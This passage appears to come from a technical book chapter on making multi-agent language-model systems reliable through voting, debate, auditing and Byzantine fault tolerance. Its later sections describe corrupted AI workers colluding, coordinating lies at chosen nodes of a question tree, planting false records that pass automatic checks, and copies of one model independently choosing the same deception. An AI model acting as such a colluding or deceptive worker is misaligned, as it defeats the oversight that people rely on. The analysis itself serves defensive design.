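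In the Hanoi puzzle that share was evidently tiny. One flawless run of a million steps suggests, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3 votes in a million pick a wrong answer. But at that limit only one run in twenty would finish without an error, so a single success isn't enough to show whether the system nearly always works or was lucky.

Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the question for each voter on steps that voters keep getting wrong. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that a related idea, giving the voters different reasoning strategies, did not help in competition mathematics.

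### Less tidy tasks

Every prompt included the strategy, so the puzzle tested whether models can carry out a plan. No voter had to choose a subquestion, so the puzzle did not test for mistakes like that of the official who forgets to ask about the women who left the trial. Each step had one right answer, and a few lines of code could compare the voters' answers.

The voters also had no incentive to lie. Meyerson and colleagues argue that giving agents narrow tasks and running them independently would make collusion harder, but the experiment did not test this.

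In a smaller experiment in the same paper, models do vote on how to split questions. A model breaks a multiplication problem into two simpler problems and proposes how to combine their answers. Other calls vote on which split to use, and later on which combined answer to accept. The system splits problems up to five levels deep. As the team raised k, accuracy rose to 100% for five-digit numbers and 95% for six-digit ones. This setup is closer to a real question tree, although multiplication also has a single right answer.

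Correct programs are rarely identical, so Sunkaraneni and colleagues replaced vote-counting with models that criticise candidate repairs to a program and compare them in pairs. A small model solved 67.0% of a standard set of programming problems with a single attempt, and 76.4% when this method chose among eight attempts. At least one of the eight was right on 79.0% of the problems, so most of the remaining failures had no correct attempt to choose.

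Information can also be lost when one call hands work to the next. MAKER avoids this because three short lists describe the position completely. In most long tasks, the next worker gets a summary, which may leave out something that matters later. Anchan and Sen model both this loss and the tendency of a worker who keeps everything in view to make more mistakes as the text grows. In their model, the best number of steps per worker rises with the square root of the loss per handoff. With illustrative numbers for reconciling a ledger, including a loss of about 2% per handoff, each worker should handle four or five transactions, and one step per worker is wasteful.

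They then tested the model's predictions on a ledger task, comparing one agent with a chain of fresh agents that each handled five steps. The chain did better at all three lengths tested (20, 50 and 100 steps), and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. These ledgers were all far shorter than the Hanoi puzzle. In a task of a million handoffs, the loss at each one would have to be around one in a million. Voting does not reduce this loss, because every voter at the next step reads the same incomplete summary.

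*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents a theory of networks in which agents check parts of one another's work, and treats MAKER as one example of this general design. It describes the resemblance as only structural, because its checks follow fixed logical rules while MAKER relies on repeated random samples. The theory also leaves out messages that are confidently wrong, such as the wrong answers at step 10,241.

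### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system for office work, such as checking invoices and routing customer complaints. The system is named after Six Sigma, a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million. It splits a job into small actions and collects five answers to each from three inexpensive models made by different companies. It groups answers that mean the same thing and picks one from the largest group. If the vote is too close, it collects more answers, up to a total of 13.

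The paper reports that this turns workers with a 5% error rate into a system with 3.4 defects per million, a 14,700-fold improvement. The figure appears in a table of results from three business uses, but according to an appendix, the defect rates were calculated with the binomial formula, assuming that errors are independent. Confirming such a low rate would take millions of actions with known answers.

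The figure is doubtful even as a calculation. For 13 independent voters with a 5% error rate, the formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, and 3.4 is the standard's target. The system also doesn't always ask 13 voters. If at least four of the first five give the same wrong answer, it can accept that answer without asking the other eight. With independent errors, at least four of the first five are wrong about 30 times per million.

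Correlation does much more damage. Patel and colleagues give the correlation between errors in their mixed panel as about 0.08, on a scale where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 means that the voters always fail together. They also provide a formula for correlated voters, in which ρ is the correlation:

error = (1 − ρ) × (error if votes were independent) + ρ × ε

With ρ = 0.08 and ε = 5%, this gives 0.4%, or about 4,000 defects per million. The system would be about 12 times better than a single worker, not 14,700 times. The paper nevertheless concludes that the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99. This appears to be an algebra error, because its expression for the highest tolerable correlation actually equals one minus that correlation. The correct limit for 13 voters is about 0.00005.

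The figure of 4,000 is not a reliable prediction either. The formula assumes that the voters sometimes all copy one answer and otherwise err independently, but Anchan and Sen show that the same correlation can arise in other ways. If it arises because some questions are slightly harder than others, a large panel can still remove nearly all the errors. When a few questions that mislead most voters cause the correlation, Anchan and Sen's upper limit on the remaining errors works out to 1.8% for these values, or 18,000 per million.

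Patel and colleagues report one observation that bears on whether the voters erred independently. About 11% of actions led to a contested vote, such as a 3–2 split, whereas five independent voters with a 5% error rate would split 3–2 only about 2% of the time. They say that contested votes were most common on ambiguous tasks, and that voting failed when a task was ambiguous or needed knowledge that none of the models had.

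### Errors in linked steps

The tax-determination pilot, *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (August 2026), used no voting, but it measured where errors begin and how far they spread. It ran 40 invented sales, mostly cross-border, five times each in every set-up. Each sale requires five linked decisions, such as which country's tax applies and whether the buyer or the seller must account for it. A conventional program supplies the correct answer to each decision.

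With one worker making all five decisions, 72% of runs were right. The figure was 83% with two or three workers and 77% with five. The sample is too small to show that three workers are better than five, but the step where runs first went wrong clearly changed. With one worker, 23 of the 56 wrong runs first went wrong at the choice of country. With five workers, only 6 of 46 did, while 39 first went wrong at the last decision, where a worker had to combine records that others had produced. So a step's error rate depends on how the work is divided, and ε measured under one arrangement may not predict ε under another well. MAKER's formula uses the same p for every step, which suits a puzzle whose steps are much alike.

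In the pilot, the experimenter also sabotaged runs by replacing one worker's record in each with a false one that had the right format and cited a plausible rule. Accuracy fell to between 31% and 41% in the set-ups with one to five workers. The automatic checks covered format and consistency, so they usually accepted the false record, as MAKER's filter would probably have done. The system later replaced the record in about 78% of cases, but often after other workers had relied on it, and the replacement could be wrong too. Ordinary breakdowns did much less harm. When the experimenter forced a worker to time out, retrying kept accuracy at about its usual level, and raised it to 88% in the one-worker set-up.

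A vote at the sabotaged step would have helped if the other voters had worked from clean inputs. Votes at later steps would have come too late, because every voter would already have received the false record.

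## Voting when there are many acceptable answers

Votes are easy to count in the Hanoi puzzle because all correct answers are identical. Suppose the ministry accepts the malaria drug and asks its workers how doctors should watch for liver trouble. One worker recommends a blood test every month. Another would test only women with a history of liver disease, and a third would teach patients the warning signs and test anyone who reports them. All three recommendations may be good, but each gets only one vote, the same as a careless fourth worker's answer that no precautions are necessary.

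Grouping answers by meaning, as the Six Sigma Agent does, helps when workers give the same advice in different words, but these recommendations differ in substance. Merging them is also risky, since combining halves of two good plans can make a bad plan.

In 2016 Paul Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a voting scheme for questions with many acceptable answers. It is meant to offset the errors that build up when amplification combines the work of many workers. The workers vote on which proposals are acceptable, so the proposals don't have to match.

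### An approval vote among three workers

The scheme works as follows:

1. Draw three workers at random.
2. Let them talk for a while.
3. Ask each of them to propose an action.
4. Ask each of them which of the three proposals they approve of. They may approve of more than one.
5. Pick at random among the proposals with the most approvals.

Christiano assumes that the supply of workers is ε-close to a benign policy. A policy fully describes what a worker would do in every situation, and a benign policy is acceptable in all of them. Being ε-close to one means, roughly, that a randomly drawn worker is good with probability 1 − ε and otherwise may do anything, including deliberate harm. Chance affects only which worker is drawn, and a good worker is good on every question.

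If each of the three workers has a 1% chance of being bad, all three are good 97.0% of the time, and any of their proposals is acceptable. At least two are bad 0.03% of the time, and the scheme then probably fails. In the remaining 2.9% of cases, two workers are good and one is bad.

If the group chose a proposal at random in those cases, it would pick the bad one a third of the time. The chance that one of the three workers is bad is about 3ε, so the failure rate would be about ε, which is no better than asking a single worker.

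Approval voting can do better. Suppose two good workers approve each other's proposals and reject the bad one. Each good proposal then has at least two approvals, while the bad one has only its author's. If one good worker mistakenly approves the bad proposal, all three proposals can tie at two approvals, and the bad one wins a third of the time. If both good workers approve it, it wins outright.

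The table gives the resulting failure rates. The calculation assumes that good workers always approve good proposals, that the bad proposal fools each good worker independently, and that the bad worker approves only its own proposal. It counts every case with two or more bad workers as a failure.

| Chance that a bad proposal fools a good worker | Chance that it beats two good proposals | Failure rate, ε = 1% | Failure rate, ε = 0.1% |
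|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.030% | 0.0003% |
| 1% | 0.7% | 0.050% | 0.0023% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.24% | 0.021% |
| 25% | 19% | 0.58% | 0.056% |
| 41% | 33% | 1.0% | 0.10% |

Suppose each worker is bad with probability ε. If good workers are never fooled, the scheme fails only when two workers are bad at once, so the failure rate is of order ε², as in a three-way majority vote on matching answers. Making workers ten times more reliable then makes the group a hundred times more reliable. If a single bad worker can sometimes win, the failure rate falls roughly in proportion to ε. Above 41%, the vote does worse than choosing an answer at random.

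Christiano hopes that good workers can recognise good proposals at least somewhat better than chance. Even a modest advantage would help, because the procedure can treat a group of three as one worker and run again with three such groups. If bad proposals fool good workers 10% of the time at every stage, nine workers reduce the failure rate from 1% to about 0.05%, and 27 workers reduce it to about 0.01%. The failure rate falls more slowly than it does on questions where the answers match, for which seven votes fail 1 time in 2.9 million.

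Without any such advantage, the scheme achieves nothing. Christiano's example is a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each worker picks one of the hundred at random. If the workers with good answers can't recognise each other's answers as good, the bad answer looks like the rest. A thousand workers would give each answer, including the bad one, about ten votes, and no method of counting could bring the error below 1%.

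### A plan that any worker can continue

The scheme is harder to apply when one decision depends on another. Suppose three good workers each plan an investigation into why women left the malaria trial early. One wants to interview the women, another to compare hospital records, and the third to look for clinics where unusually many women left. The interviews win the vote, but only the worker who proposed them knows what they should establish and what to do next. If that worker later fails, the other two can't carry on the plan.

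Christiano answers that the workers must be able to build a shared plan that serves the same purpose as the one each would have kept in mind, so that any of them can continue it. It would also be enough if every pair could build such a plan, as long as the third worker could arbitrate if one of the pair later failed.

In MAKER, every prompt contained the strategy, so the agents already shared a plan. An investigation also depends on hunches and on reasons for rejecting other approaches, which a worker may not think to write down. One bad worker could also plant a flaw in the shared plan, and all three workers would follow it.

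### When the scheme can work

The workers need roughly equal abilities, which copies of one model have almost by definition. A bad worker that can't get its own proposal accepted can still choose between the two good ones by approving one of them. If it is no cleverer than the others, they can counter this by favouring the better proposal. A much cleverer bad worker could pick the proposal with a flaw that the others can't foresee. Drawing three workers also gives three chances of including such a worker, so in the worst case the failure rate could rise from 1% to about 3%.

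The second condition concerns time. Ordinary redundancy triples the total work but leaves each worker's task unchanged. In Christiano's scheme, each worker must also read the other proposals and argue about them. If that takes five of a worker's 15 minutes, only ten are left for thinking, and the group may be more reliable but less capable than one worker with the full 15 minutes.

The gain in reliability must also be worth this loss. Suppose one round of amplification adds Δ′ to the system's capability and multiplies its error rate by R′. One round of approval voting divides the error rate by R, at a cost of Δ in capability. Undoing the damage from amplification then takes log R′ / log R rounds of voting, so the system makes progress only if

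Δ · log R′ / log R < Δ′

For a node that relies on ten decisions, R′ is about 10. With ε = 1% and good workers who are never fooled, R is 34, so one round of voting more than repairs the damage. If bad proposals fool good workers 10% of the time, R is only about 4.2, so repairing the damage takes about 1.6 rounds, and each round must use up no more than 63% of the capability that amplification added.

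If the failure rate is of order ε², R grows as ε shrinks, so a sufficiently reliable starting point almost guarantees progress. Otherwise, progress depends on the values of R and Δ. Christiano thought the condition plausible but far from certain, and noted that the reliability of people and of the training process also limits how small ε can get.

A reader of the proposal objected that this assumes a small chance of failure on every input. If workers usually fail on some question, voting makes failure on it even more likely. Christiano agreed that a benign policy has to be benign on all inputs, and treated policies that fail on a small fraction of inputs as a separate problem, which he called security amplification.

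The reader suggested that the scheme makes more sense as protection against workers that become "incorrigible", meaning that they stop accepting correction, whatever the question. But the reader also asked why a worker would become incorrigible at random, since some particular input would presumably cause it. And if every question is small enough to be safe, it is unclear why any worker would fail at all. This is a serious gap in the proposal. Some failures do happen by chance because a model's output is sampled randomly, but MAKER's trouble at step 10,241 suggests that others depend on the input.

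### Talking before the vote

Christiano's workers talk before they make their proposals, which can spread a correct insight or a confident misreading. If only one of five officials notices that the table on page 112 omits the women who fell ill and quit, the point will be lost in a plain vote, but that official might persuade the other four in conversation.

Researchers usually call such conversations multi-agent debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) distinguishes them from debate as an oversight method, in which a judge weighs competing arguments. In multi-agent debate, participants revise their own answers, usually over several rounds, and then vote. A fair test therefore has to compare discussion followed by a vote with a vote alone.

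Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, made this comparison with five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions. A single copy of Qwen2.5-7B averaged 72.1%, an immediate vote among five copies averaged 76.9%, and the best of nine discussion formats averaged 73.8%. With Llama3.1-8B, the corresponding figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Discussion reduced accuracy most in arithmetic, where an immediate vote of the Qwen copies was right 99% of the time. The vote was right 76% of the time after two rounds in which every copy saw all the others' answers, and 67% of the time after five rounds. On medical questions, the Qwen copies did slightly better with discussion.

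Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a model in which each participant keeps a tally for every possible answer. Each time a peer gives an answer, the participant adds to that answer's tally, and it answers in proportion to its tallies. If the peers are on average as likely to be right as the participant, the exchange leaves the participant's expected chance of being right unchanged. (Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.)

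Such an exchange can still make a vote less accurate. Suppose five workers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent. A majority vote taken before they talk is right 68% of the time. If they instead talk until they all agree, and the talk favours neither right nor wrong answers, the agreed answer is right only 60% of the time.

Whether discussion helps depends mainly on whether participants judge each other's reasons or only count answers. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses both the martingale result and a proof by Hu and colleagues that discussion can beat an immediate vote under other assumptions. Choi and colleagues also tested an idealised rule under which participants who gave the right answer never changed it. Average accuracy rose above 82%, so participants lose much of the potential benefit of discussion by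 abandoning right answers. The rule can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers in advance.

A discussion takes more calls than an immediate vote, so *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared the two using equal numbers of responses. Three copies of a model discussed each question for three rounds, while a control used nine independent samples from the same model. The table shows the average accuracy of 23 small models, in per cent. For biographies, accuracy is the share of checkable claims that judges found supported.

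| Task | One copy | Discussion | Nine independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 87.9 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Academic questions | 69.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |
| Common sense | 72.6 | 78.3 | 80.6 |
| Biographies | 54.6 | 55.6 | 64.6 |

Discussion helped on the three question-answering tasks, but no more than extra samples did. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens in total, because the copies had to reread each other's answers. The time and attention that discussion requires, which worried Christiano, are therefore substantial for language models as well. Discussion at first appeared 1.8 points worse than sampling, until the team found that long transcripts had overflowed the models' input limits.

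Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. In teams of different models, accuracy rose from 84.6% to 87.2% after the models first saw each other's answers, then stayed flat through the fifth round. Some of that benefit may come from having a second attempt. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports that on a hard set of academic questions, models correcting their own work alone did at least as well as models discussing in groups.

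Biographies are closest to the advice the ministry wants, since two good biographies may share few sentences. Discussion raised their accuracy by only one point. Choi and colleagues also tried summaries of news articles and found that discussion barely changed how closely the best summary matched a reference text. That is a weak test, because a good summary can use different words from the reference.

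### When discussion beats a vote

Averages can hide large effects in both directions. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) found discussion only slightly ahead of voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, break the difference into three parts:

- Discussion gains when the vote would have been wrong, but an outvoted participant had the right answer and persuades the group.
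- It also gains when nobody had the right answer at first and someone finds it during the discussion.
- It loses when the vote would have been right and the participants talk themselves out of the answer.

In one test, four slightly altered copies of Qwen3-4B answered 300 questions. The initial vote was right on 72.3% of them, and at least one copy was right on 84.0%, leaving nearly 12 percentage points to recover. Discussion raised the final accuracy to 76.3%. But by the fifth round, the share of questions on which any copy was right had also fallen to 76.3%, because copies with outvoted right answers had either persuaded enough others to change the vote or switched to wrong answers.

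Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a model can tell good reasoning from bad, as Christiano's scheme requires. Using questions that a group had answered both correctly and incorrectly, they showed a model one peer's reasoning with every statement of the answer removed. Correct reasoning moved the model further towards the right answer than equally long incorrect reasoning did, for both models and both sets of questions tested. This supports Christiano's hope, but the incorrect reasoning came from honest mistakes, whereas a bad worker would write its proposal to persuade.

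Their results for ordinary discussion are better than those of Ferreira and colleagues. Under a budget that the team treated as equal, discussion among copies of Qwen3-4B averaged 74.8% accuracy on eight sets of questions, compared with 71.6% for a vote of twenty. But more than three quarters of that lead comes from one set of 60 moral questions, where accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Other comparisons also disagree. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) cites one study that put discussion 1.3 points ahead at equal computing cost, which is within the margin of error. In another, several multi-agent designs could compete with a single call only when their source text was heavily corrupted.

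For a question with one checkable answer, voting without discussion is therefore the safer default. Discussion is worth trying when someone in the minority is likely to have the right answer and the others can recognise that it is right.

### Auditing the point of disagreement

If workers can judge reasons, a system can ask them to do so directly. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that compares several solutions to the same question at the points where they diverge.

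The system cuts each written solution into steps and merges steps that mean nearly the same thing. Solutions that begin alike share a path, which splits where they start to differ. This forms a "reasoning tree" of rival solutions to one question, unlike a question tree, which divides the question itself. At each split, a model called the auditor reads the steps before it and the next few steps on each branch. It chooses the branch with better support and continues to the next split. The system can also keep several branches open in case an early choice was wrong.

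In an example about ordering pizza, most solutions reached the same wrong answer. One branch mixed up quantities for pizzas of different sizes, and another counted a person called Kate without any basis in the question. The auditor rejected both and chose the minority answer, which was correct.

The auditor could easily learn to favour whichever branch has more supporters. Yang and colleagues therefore trained it on splits where one branch led to a right answer and another to a wrong one, and varied which branch had more support. They tested it with small models on four sets of mathematics and general knowledge questions, under four ways of organising the group. On average, it was about 3.2 points more accurate than a majority vote.

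On school mathematics problems where the majority answer was wrong but at least one solution was right, the auditor found the right answer 65% of the time. A model that judged the full solutions did so 6.7% of the time. The auditor also used 45% fewer tokens than that judge, because it read only the passages around each point where the solutions diverged.

The auditor overturned 2.7% of the correct majorities. At these rates, it beats a vote only if there is at least one recoverable wrong majority for every 24 correct ones. Stronger workers leave fewer wrong majorities to correct. The gain on school mathematics was 3.3 to 4.1 points with the weakest model tested and 0.4 to 0.7 points with the strongest.

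The procedure doesn't require the final answers to match, so the ministry could try it on advice about liver trouble. If two recommendations differ because one worker assumes that the women who quit the trial were healthy, the auditor can examine that assumption. But if one worker recommends monthly blood tests and another recommends teaching patients the warning signs, there may be no mistake to find. Yang and colleagues tested only questions with known right answers, so their results don't show how well an auditor would choose between such recommendations.

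The auditor is also a single point of failure, like von Neumann's vote-counter. It can help only if the workers reason differently and at least one of them reasons correctly. If every worker trusts the incomplete table on page 112, their solutions won't disagree about it, and the auditor will have no reason to check it.

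## Corrupted workers who act together

A figure in chapter 4 does not match its source, but two of the three workers who check it have agreed beforehand to say that it does. They outvote the honest worker. The 2–1 result looks the same to the ministry as one in which a single worker misread the page. The failure rate of about 1 in 3,400 for a panel of three does not apply, because the two wrong answers were coordinated.

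Engineers call such a failure a Byzantine fault. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, defines it as arbitrary and malicious behaviour by a component, possibly in collusion with other faulty components. Such a worker may lie, stay silent, answer honestly for months and then lie once, or give one colleague the answer 14 and another 41. Since nobody can predict this behaviour, designers ask how many faulty components a system can tolerate, whatever those components do, instead of relying on error rates.

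### Three generals and one traitor

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes several divisions of the Byzantine army surrounding a city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat, but some of them are traitors. They could vote by each sending an opinion to all the others and following the majority, but a traitor can send "attack" to some generals and "retreat" to others. The loyal generals then count different votes, and part of the army may attack alone.

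Lamport and colleagues therefore study a smaller task, in which one general (the commander) sends an order to the rest (the lieutenants). All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

With three generals, a single traitor makes this impossible. Suppose the first lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, while the second lieutenant reports hearing "retreat". Either the second lieutenant is lying or the commander gave two different orders, and the first lieutenant cannot tell which. The commander may be loyal, so the first lieutenant has to attack. By the same reasoning, a second lieutenant who hears "retreat" from the commander has to retreat. A disloyal commander can therefore split them by sending a different order to each.

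A fourth general solves the problem. The commander sends an order to three lieutenants, who tell one another what they heard, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant is the traitor, the two loyal ones each have at least two true reports. If the commander is the traitor, the three loyal lieutenants relay their orders honestly, so they all have the same three reports and make the same choice, whatever the commander sent.

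In general, reaching agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 generals. If 3f were enough, three generals could reach agreement despite one traitor by each simulating f generals, because the traitor would control only f of the 3f. But three generals cannot do this. Tolerating more traitors also takes more rounds of relaying. The smallest army that can tolerate one traitor sends 9 messages for each order, and the number rises to 156 for two traitors and 3,609 for three.

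Engineers had generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them, until *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) proved otherwise. The proof relies on traitors being able to lie about what others told them. If the generals sign their orders and nobody can forge a signature, the lieutenants can compare orders and detect a commander who sent conflicting ones. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor. But a majority vote still needs 2f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors, because signatures don't stop traitors from outvoting a loyal minority.

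### Which bound fits a question tree

A trusted vote counter makes the task easier because each worker sends it one answer, leaving only one set of votes to count. If f of 2f + 1 workers are corrupted, the f + 1 honest ones are the majority. Schneider also gives 2f + 1 as the number for replicated computers, provided every honest computer receives the same requests in the same order.

Meeting that condition can itself require the larger number. *Separating Agreement from Execution for Byzantine Fault Tolerant Services* (Yin, Martin and colleagues, 2003) presents a system in which one group of servers agrees on the order of requests and another carries them out. The first group needs 3f + 1 members to tolerate f faults, but the second needs only a simple majority of correct members. This saves money because the servers that carry out requests cost more than those that only order them.

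In the ministry's tree, an ordinary program can hand out the questions, record each answer once, count the votes and give the same winning answer to every voter at the next level. If the ministry controls that program, each node needs 2f + 1 workers. If the workers instead pass answers directly to one another, a corrupted worker can report 14 to one voter and 41 to another. The tree then needs either signatures or 3f + 1 workers per node.

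Even if everyone receives the same words, they may interpret them differently. Lamport and colleagues point out that even when all processors read an input from the same wire, a faulty device can send a borderline signal that some read as 0 and others as 1. A vague sub-answer could have the same effect. If a corrupted worker writes that liver trouble was "not unusually common", one voter may take this as reassurance and another as a warning.

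Language models also break an assumption behind the 2f + 1 rule. *Non-determinism in Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Replication* (Cachin, Schubert and Vukolić, 2016) explains that the standard method of replication requires deterministic programs, which always produce the same output from the same input. Two honest copies of a language model can give different answers to the same question, and one of those may be wrong. If f of the 2f + 1 workers are traitors, a correct majority may need every honest worker to be right. With three workers, one of them a traitor, a mistake by either honest worker on a yes-or-no question gives the traitor a majority. If ε is 1%, this happens 2% of the time, which is worse than asking one honest worker. Five workers with one traitor fail only 0.06% of the time.

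Honest workers can also agree on a wrong answer, because a solution to the generals problem ensures only that the honest parties use the same value. Lamport and colleagues wanted to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they did not try to define a bad plan. They argue that traitors can swing a majority vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, in which case neither choice is really bad. This may be true of a decision to attack, but the table on page 112 lists a particular number, and an evenly divided panel can still wrongly settle on 41.

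### Choosing where to lie

With three votes per node, the ministry's tree makes 3,333 calls. Two corrupted workers, or 0.06% of the total, can decide the outcome if both answer the question at the root. Two wrong answers placed at random would land on the same node in only about one tree in 1,700.

The two workers could hide a flaw on page 112 at any of the four nodes on the path from that check to the root, so extra votes at the root alone would not stop them. If f corrupted workers can choose where to gather, every node needs at least 2f + 1 votes, because the ministry doesn't know which node they will choose. With ten such workers, the ministry would need 21 votes at every node, which takes 23,331 calls.

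### Random committees

The ministry can prevent this by assigning workers to questions at random. If 20% of a large pool of workers are corrupted and always vote together, a random committee of three has a corrupted majority 10.4% of the time, and a committee of 11 has one about 1.2% of the time.

A 1.2% chance of a corrupted majority in each committee is still far too high for a whole tree, because about 13 of its 1,111 committees of 11 will have one. The ministry needs committees of 41 to keep the chance of one or more corrupted majorities in the tree below 1%. The table uses the binomial formula to give the committee size needed at other levels of corruption.

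| Share of workers who are corrupted | Committee size | Calls for 1,111 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19 | 21,109 |
| 20% | 41 | 45,551 |
| 30% | 105 | 116,655 |
| 40% | 451 | 501,061 |

These committee sizes don't account for mistakes by honest workers. If honest workers are wrong 1% of the time and 20% of the pool is corrupted, the committee has to grow from 41 to 45 members.

A smaller committee is enough if the ministry only wants to avoid missing one particular flaw. To hide it, the corrupted workers need a majority in at least one of four committees. They get one 36% of the time with committees of three, 4.6% with committees of 11 and 0.6% with committees of 19. With committees of 19, though, they would also control one or two other committees in a typical tree, where they could raise false alarms that make the ministry reject a sound report.

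Random assignment works only if the corrupted workers cannot influence or predict it. Someone who sees the list of committees in advance needs to bribe only a majority of the members of one committee. If an attacker can easily register new workers, for example by running many copies of a model under different names, they can also raise the corrupted share of the pool.

If every worker is a copy of one corrupted model, random assignment doesn't help, since every committee is entirely corrupted. If the model has a 20% chance of being corrupted, so does the whole tree, whatever the size of the committees. The copies may not need to communicate, because if they reason in the same way, each may choose the same lie. This weakens the suggestion by Meyerson and colleagues that running agents independently on narrow tasks makes collusion harder.

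If the ministry has models from five companies and suspects that one company's models are corrupted, it can do better by putting one worker from each company on every node than by drawing workers at random. Each node then gets four honest votes out of five. Random committees of five from the same pool would have a corrupted majority 5.8% of the time.

### When most of the workers are corrupted

Larger committees make majority voting less reliable if more than half the pool is corrupted. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar, 2016) proved that good ratings are still recoverable if someone trustworthy can judge a small number of items. In its model, a manager uses many raters to find the best of many items, such as the top tenth. A share α of the raters, possibly well below one half, is reliable. The rest may do anything, including collude with full knowledge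 of how the reliable raters behave.

Reliable raters roughly agree with one another, so they form one large group. If 30% of raters are reliable, at most three separate groups can be that large. The manager can rate a few randomly chosen items and trust the group whose ratings best match the manager's own.

The groups are hard to find because each rater sees only a few items, and two raters almost never see the same ones. The algorithm therefore considers all the ratings together, as a large table with most entries missing. It estimates which items each rater would rate highest, while limiting how many different patterns of opinion the table can contain. The reliable raters' rows then come out nearly alike.

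Let β be the share of items the manager wants to select and ε the permitted loss in their average quality, compared with the best possible selection. (Here ε is not a worker's error rate.) With equal numbers of raters and items, the method succeeds with 99% probability if the work is at least proportional to

ratings per rater: 1 / (βα³ε⁴)

ratings by the manager: log(1/(αβε)) / (βε²)

Neither the work per rater nor the manager's work grows with the number of raters. Halving the reliable share of raters multiplies each rater's work by eight but hardly increases the manager's. Halving the permitted loss multiplies each rater's work by 16 and the manager's by slightly over four. The theorem leaves out the constant factors, so it doesn't show how many ratings a real project would need.

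The manager's own ratings are essential when reliable raters are in the minority. Corrupted raters could copy the reliable raters' exact pattern of ratings but apply it to different items, praising bad items as consistently as the reliable raters praise good ones. The manager couldn't then tell from their ratings alone which group to believe. In Steinhardt and colleagues' method, the manager rates items after everyone else has finished, so the corrupted raters can't adapt to the manager's ratings.

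The ministry could apply this idea to the thousand small checks at the bottom of its tree, since an official can compare a few dozen figures with their sources. It is harder to apply near the root, where nobody can judge the answers directly. The guarantee also concerns average quality, which one well-placed lie barely changes. A group that lies about 1% of claims would pass 20 random spot checks 82% of the time. The proof assumes that reliable raters make independent errors, but the errors of copies of one model may be correlated.

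### Language models with traitors among them

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested whether small language models can reach agreement by talking. Each agent starts with a random number from 0 to 50 and has no reason to prefer any particular number. In every round, the agents propose numbers to one another with short justifications, then vote on whether to stop. The group succeeds if at least two thirds vote to stop within 50 rounds and all honest agents then hold the same number, which must be one that an honest agent started with.

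Even without traitors, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded 67.4% of the time, and the smaller Qwen3-8B succeeded 15.8% of the time. Groups of four did better than groups of 16 (46.6% versus 33.3%). For the larger model, the success rate fell from 75.4% to 59.1% when the instructions mentioned that traitors might be present, although none were.

Berdoz and colleagues then added between one and four traitors to a group of eight honest agents, and success became even rarer. The traitors usually kept the group from settling on any number, even though the simulation did not let them send different messages to different agents. They seldom got the group to settle on an invalid number. A missing answer is safer for the ministry than a wrong one, because the ministry can ask again.

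A few lines of code solve the version without traitors, for example by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed in the first round. That simplicity is a good reason to leave agreement to a program where possible. Both models are small, so the results may not apply to the strongest current models.

Other experiments use questions with right answers and report much better results. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that tolerated six Byzantine agents out of seven, where the classical bound is two. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence score, and adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group then chooses the answer with the highest average confidence.

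In one version, a separate program estimates confidence from the model's internal activity. This version was right on all ten mathematics questions and all ten safety questions in every communication network tested. Another version, in which the agents state their own confidence, was right on 90% to 100% of the mathematics questions but only 20% to 40% of the safety questions.

The "Byzantine" agents in this experiment were weaker models that did not try to deceive anyone. Zheng and colleagues also picked questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one wrong. The experiment therefore tests whether confidence scores can identify the more capable model. It doesn't show that the method can withstand six deceptive agents.

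*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tests the method against agents that give wrong answers and always report full confidence. It compares the method with a new one, in which each agent ignores the others' reported confidence and scores their answers itself. In each of six rounds, an agent discards up to three answers that it rates below its own, starting with the worst, and uses the rest to revise its answer. The table shows how often the majority of all seven agents was right at the end, with ranges for different communication networks.

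| Questions | Liars among seven agents | Trusting reported confidence | Scoring answers independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 1 | 35–43% | 79–80% |
| Common sense | 1 | 17–27% | 73–83% |
| Harder mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1 | 0% | 77–83% |
| Harder mathematics (HMMT-25) | 3 | 10% | 93% |

A single liar defeated the earlier method, while independent scoring held up against three liars out of seven. But in the test with three liars, the four honest agents were copies of GPT-5.6-sol, and all of them answered every question correctly before the discussion began. An immediate vote would have been right every time, by four votes to three. The discussion took 91 calls per question instead of seven and lowered accuracy to 93%.

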